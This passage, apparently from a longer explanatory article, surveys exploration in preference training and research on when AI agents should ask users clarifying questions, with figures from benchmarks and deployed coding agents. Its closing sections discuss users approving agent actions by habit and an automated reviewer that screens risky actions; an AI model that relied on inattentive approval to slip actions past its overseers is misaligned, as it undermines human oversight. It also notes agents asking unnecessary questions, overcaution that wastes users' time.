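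In an ordinary bandit, a greedy agent can permanently drop a good option after a few bad results, but the drift penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any possible reward model gives each reply at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the starting model. With β = 1, a reply that the starting model gives 1% of the time keeps a probability of at least 0.37%, so the agent will keep sampling it and can correct its mistake.

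Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows only as

e^(1/β) × D × log T,

apart from other factors, where D measures how many different ways new comparisons can surprise the agent. The agent doesn't need to know its own uncertainty, which saves a great deal of computation. The proof assumes that people's preferences match one of a known, finite list of models, though the researchers note that standard methods can relax the finiteness. It also requires a starting model that chooses its replies at random, and it counts only replies that this model can produce.

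The factor e^(1/β) is the weak point because it grows rapidly as β shrinks. The table uses a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1. It keeps just the factors in β and T from the two bounds, so it shows only how the bounds change with the penalty.

| β | Lowest chance of giving a reply that started at 1% | Greedy: e^(1/β) × log T | Li and Yan: T^((β+1)/(β+2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 270 | 38 | 10,000 |
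| 0.2 | 1 in 15,000 | 2,050 | 1,870 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2.2 million | 304,000 | 1,390 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 5 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^22 | 1,070 |

When the penalty is strong, the greedy agent has a much better guarantee. At the values cited for InstructGPT, its guarantee is useless because the bound is far larger than the most an agent could lose in a million rounds. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves a similar result. If the penalty is strong, the randomness of the starting model provides enough exploration, and the bound no longer depends explicitly on D. As the penalty weakens, added exploration can give a better guarantee.

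Wu and colleagues tested their agent in small simulations with six possible replies and β = 1, a setting that favours it in theory. Its regret was still slightly higher than that of optimistic agents, but grew at a similar rate.

The range of the rewards matters as much as β, since the formula depends only on their ratio. Zhang and colleagues used a β of 0.03, and training with an exploration bonus raised the average reward on general instructions from −7.92 to 0.66. The ratio was therefore at least 286, far too large for the greedy guarantee to be useful. DPO without the bonus still worked well, raising the average to −0.02, so ordinary random variation in the replies produced most of the improvement and deliberate exploration added a little more.

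The Google DeepMind results favour deliberate exploration, since chosen pairs beat random ones when both methods used fresh replies. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem, because Asghari and colleagues penalise drift from a running average of recent models, which moves during training. The model can therefore end up far from where it started, with no guarantee that it will still sometimes produce the replies it has moved away from.

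A direct test would train the same model with and without deliberate exploration at several penalty strengths, using the same number of labels each time. Zhang and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 0.1 and got similar results, but they always included the exploration bonus. The test would also need many rounds to show whether exploration helps more as training continues. In their three rounds, DEPO's lead over DPO grew from 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points on prompts like those in training, but shrank from 2.1 to 1.6 on general instructions.

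The test should also use human raters, since programs supplied the labels in all of these experiments. AERO's rater always gave the same answer to the same question, while people are inconsistent and may find the most informative pairs the hardest to judge. Finally, the test should measure the quality of the finished model. Regret counts every poor reply during training, but if only paid raters see those replies, a developer may accept more of them to get a better model.

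## Language-model assistants deciding whether to ask the user

The raters who compare replies during training also influence whether the finished assistant asks its users questions. Suppose someone asks who won the football championship, and 60% of people who ask this mean American football while 40% mean soccer. One reply names the American football winner, and another asks which sport the person means. A rater who sees only these two replies will probably choose the first if they meant American football, because the clarifying question doesn't yet give them an answer. The guess then wins about 60% of comparisons, and training makes guessing more common. If raters could answer the clarifying question and see the next reply, asking could lead to the right answer for all of them, while the guess is right for only 60%.

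In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why language models so often guess. Knox had helped create TAMER, the reward-button system that relies on the trainer for foresight. Raters have more trouble supplying that foresight because they would have to predict how the model will use an answer it hasn't received.

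### Labels that include the next turn

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on questions that people had typed into Google. Several annotators had answered each one, and they often read it differently. To label the possible replies to a question, the researchers used four steps:

1. A language model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each answer that the annotators gave, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each clarifying question.
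3. A second model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
4. A program scores each clarifying question and the direct answer by the share of simulated users who got what they wanted. The direct answer wins ties.

The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a system finds more of the accepted answers and falls when it gives wrong ones.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
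|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated next turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The two systems that always ask learned from the same candidate questions, so the difference of about 4 to 6 points comes from the labels. But part of the benefit of asking may be artificial. With Llama 2, asking raised the score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one accepted answer. The simulated user had access to that answer, and its replies may have contained hints, although the researchers discarded any reply that included the answer itself.

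The training was less successful at teaching models when to ask. The Llama 2 system that could choose when to ask did so 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. The labels also give almost no weight to the user's time. A question is ranked above a direct answer if it helps even one more simulated user, so the penalty for asking matters only in a tie.

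### Rewards for the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead and did charge for the user's time. To score a reply, their program simulates how the conversation might continue, with another language model playing the user. It then averages the following reward over the simulated conversations:

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score.

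Tokens are the pieces of words the user has to read or write, and λ sets the penalty for each. A language model gives the engagement score. The program judges a reply by simulating at most w further turns.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model guesses, without asking, that it should also remove common words, but the user didn't want them removed. The trained model first asks about such choices. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured the guess. A reward for task success alone gave both replies 0, since the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. Scoring the replies by looking two or three turns ahead strongly favoured the question.

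The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way. One version of the trained model solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems in conversation with a simulated user, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model instructed to ask questions. The trained model also used about 30% fewer tokens than the original.

Then 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. People using the trained model took 10.4% less time than those using the original and 15.6% less than those using the one only told to ask questions. By these figures, telling the original model to ask questions made people about 6% slower. One participant complained that the model told to ask kept repeating the same questions, and someone who used the trained model also had to repeat information.

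In a separate test on questions about short texts, training made the model ask for clarification more often, even when the question was clear. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

### When a question pays on a long task

In a chat, a wrong guess may waste only one reply, but an agent that works alone for hours can waste far more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread a request, and that nobody notices until the end, when it has to start again. On a 100-step task, it should expect to waste 0.2 × 100 = 20 steps. On a 10-step task, it should expect to waste 2. If a question costs as much as 3 steps and settles the matter, it pays on the first task but not on the second. In general, the agent should ask if

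p × L > c,

where p is the chance of a misreading, L is the number of steps it would waste and c is the query cost. The table shows how this changes with the way the agent works.

| Situation | Expected waste, 100 steps | Expected waste, 10 steps | Cost of asking | Asking pays on tasks longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake found at the end | 20 | 2 | 3 | 15 steps |
| Half the work can be reused | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 steps |
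| User sees a draft after 10 steps | 2 | 2 | 3 | No length |
| Agent keeps working while it waits | 20 | 2 | 1.4 | 7 steps |

Looking at the draft takes the user some effort. If that counts as 1 step, the total on the long task is 3 steps, the same as asking.

In the last row, 1 of the 3 steps is the user's effort and the other 2 are waiting time. The agent works on its guess during those 2 steps and wastes them only if the guess is wrong, so waiting wastes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 steps on average. If the agent can find work that is useful under either reading, waiting wastes no steps, and asking is worthwhile on any task longer than 5 steps.

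As with the daily pies, asking at once gains little if the agent will soon learn the answer anyway. Suppose it will do the same 10-step job 30 times. If the user would correct a misreading after the first job, asking at the start saves only 2 steps on average. If nobody would notice the misreading and each wrong result is as bad as 10 wasted steps, asking saves the equivalent of 60 steps on average.

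The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo its work. If it sends the wrong invoice to a thousand customers, the damage has little to do with how many steps the task took.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They removed one piece of information from each set of instructions and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The experiment covered 84 tasks, four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows, for a set of tool-use tasks, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means what the agent should produce, and "input" means which data it should use.

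| Missing | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An agent that learned the goal at the 10% point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Learning the goal at the 30% point instead lost about three quarters of the benefit.

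These figures only weakly support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. The benefit fell from 0.13 to 0.03 between the 10% and 30% points, about the same proportional drop as for goals. They also claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their code-repair results contradict this. Agents that learned about a missing rule at the 90% point succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it. Some of the groups were small, so the exact shape of these curves is uncertain.

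The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask for missing information themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task lacked some information, so GPT-5.2's bigger problem may be that it asked too late, although the researchers call it an "over-clarifier". All three models are older than the best ones now available.

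### Working while an answer is on its way

An agent can keep working while it waits for the user's answer. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes language models that started on maths problems with a detail missing and used the detail when it arrived partway through their reasoning. They needed no extra training for this, but their accuracy fell when the detail came later.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out when an agent should ask a question if several agents rely on the same person for answers. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. The person is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the information before the person answers, it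 withdraws the question.

The aim is to minimise the sum of the penalties for each search, each notification, each answer, and the delay to each task. A withdrawn question therefore adds the penalty for interrupting the person, but not the penalty for the time a reply takes.

Searching becomes less promising with every failure. If the records contain the information with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

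pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

When p and α are both 0.5, this chance falls from 25% for the first search to 17% for the second and 10% for the third. Eventually, asking the person is the better choice.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. Searching takes time away from that work, but the person can answer while the agent keeps working. By the same reasoning, if the pie-baking robot could leave the person a note, it should do so before starting the dough.

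They also prove that no rule that treats each agent separately can always rank the waiting questions correctly, because answering one question delays all the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average penalty was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that answers are always correct, that the agents know the relevant probabilities, and that the penalty for asking a question doesn't depend on how many the person has already answered.

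### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent can't decide whether a question is worth asking if it doesn't notice that it lacks information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested whether models notice missing information in bug reports from real software projects, some rewritten to leave out details. The models had difficulty telling complete reports from incomplete ones.

In similar experiments in *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that removing information cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to do the most harm, though the ranking is uncertain. The researchers then let a separate model ask questions before the agent started, with GPT-5 playing the user.

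Asking more questions often made no difference or made results worse, partly because the replies added irrelevant text. Many of the questions were about things a user wouldn't know. Someone reporting a bug can copy an error message but usually can't describe the internal state of the program's cache. The researchers therefore trained a small model to ask for information that affects success and that a user could plausibly supply. The coding agent fixed about 37% of the bugs with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

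*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger jobs, adapted from 100 software projects on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions, then had to write the software without further help. The table shows how often the software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | All requirements supplied |
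|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, passing 67% after asking questions. So even strong models do much worse when they have to guess, and asking recovers a little over half of the loss for the two models in the table. However, the tests required specific input and output formats that the agent often had to learn from the client. A program that used the wrong format would fail even if a real client could easily have had it fixed, so the 6% probably overstates the harm of guessing.

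The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents would choose to ask, because their instructions told them to clarify important details and they faced no penalty for asking. Agents that ask only at the beginning may also miss some requirements. Of the requirements that real clients revealed after their first request, an average of 69% came out in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

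### Giving the agent the odds

One remedy is to give the agent an explicit estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, model a task as a choice between checking something and committing to an answer. The final reward is

(1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) × (a discount for each check).

Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, with a 70% chance that it is in the first. Guessing the first box earns 0.7 on average. Opening a box before guessing shows where the prize is but multiplies the reward by γ, so the agent should open one if γ is above 0.7. It can apply this rule only if it knows the 70% probability.

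The researchers therefore put such probabilities in the agent's instructions. For factual questions, they prompted the model for a confidence estimate and adjusted it using the model's past accuracy. For a task that involved reading data files, a small network predicted each file's format from its name. All the agents used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | What the agent pays for | Average reward without estimates | Average reward with estimates |
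|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a prize among three boxes | Opening a box | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Answering factual questions | Looking up documents | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Reading data files | Testing the format or running code | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Reading data files, after reinforcement learning | Testing the format or running code | 0.259 | 0.268 |

On the box task, the agent came close to the 0.649 that the researchers give for the best strategy. It made the best sequence of choices in 94% of cases, up from 23%. The gains on the other tasks were small, but the agent's behaviour changed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always tested a file's format before running any code, even when the penalty for running code was small. With the estimates, it sometimes ran the code first, though less often when the penalty was large.

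All of these penalties are for checks in the environment, not for a person's time. Ding and colleagues mention the burden on users as a reason for their work, but their agents cannot ask anyone questions. The reward formula would also need to change to account for such questions. An agent that makes twenty checks and then fails earns 0, the same as one that fails at once, so the checks don't lower its reward. But twenty questions take up the user's time whether or not the task succeeds. The agent would also need to estimate how likely the user is to know the answer, because users not knowing was a common problem with the questions about bug reports.

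### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on half a million sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

In a sample of the times Claude stopped on its own, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. When users interrupted it, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some of those interruptions might have been unnecessary if Claude had asked first. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

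*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, though about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. In these sessions, agents rarely stopped to ask. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows it. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since agents can ask more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely.

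After the agent had finished, users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. Not all of these objections involve a misread request, because an agent can understand the request and still write faulty code. The users were developers who had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

On a long task, mistakes found only after the work is done can waste a lot of effort. But most turns are short. Anthropic found a median of about 45 seconds, so the user often sees the work early. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, however, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

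Agents may be able to handle much longer tasks than these. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, so it can't be compared directly with how long an agent runs, and METR's tests have no user to consult. But if people hand over tasks of this size in one go, a misread request will waste far more work, and a question at the start will be worth more.

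### Approving by habit

If an agent asks more questions, people may stop reading them. In the 100-step example, a question saves 20 steps on average, but only if the user thinks about the answer. Suppose each trivial question asked earlier lowers the chance that the user does so by 5 percentage points. Each one then loses another 0.05 × 20 = 1 step on average, in addition to the usual 3, and ten of them halve the important question's average saving to 10 steps. The models of asking described so far leave this effect out because they subtract a fixed amount for each question.

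Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. The increase could reflect growing trust, or people getting tired of clicking "approve".

Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and Anthropic argues that this shows they are still paying attention. It is some evidence of that, but the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more attentive to begin with. The data also doesn't show how carefully people read a request before they approve it.

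The risk depends on what the agent asks. A user can approve an action without reading it, but has to think at least briefly about whether a report should use calendar or fiscal quarters. An agent could therefore request approval less often and still ask what the user wants. This would make the most sense for actions it can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take through its programming interface are irreversible, though a single one can do serious harm.

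Cursor, which makes AI coding software, uses an automated reviewer to decide which actions are too risky. The reviewer usually sends its objection back to the agent, which can then try something safer without involving the user. According to the company's early figures, about 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user at least once. This should leave people with fewer requests to approve by habit. But assessing an action's risk doesn't establish which quarters the user had in mind, so the agent still has to ask about that.
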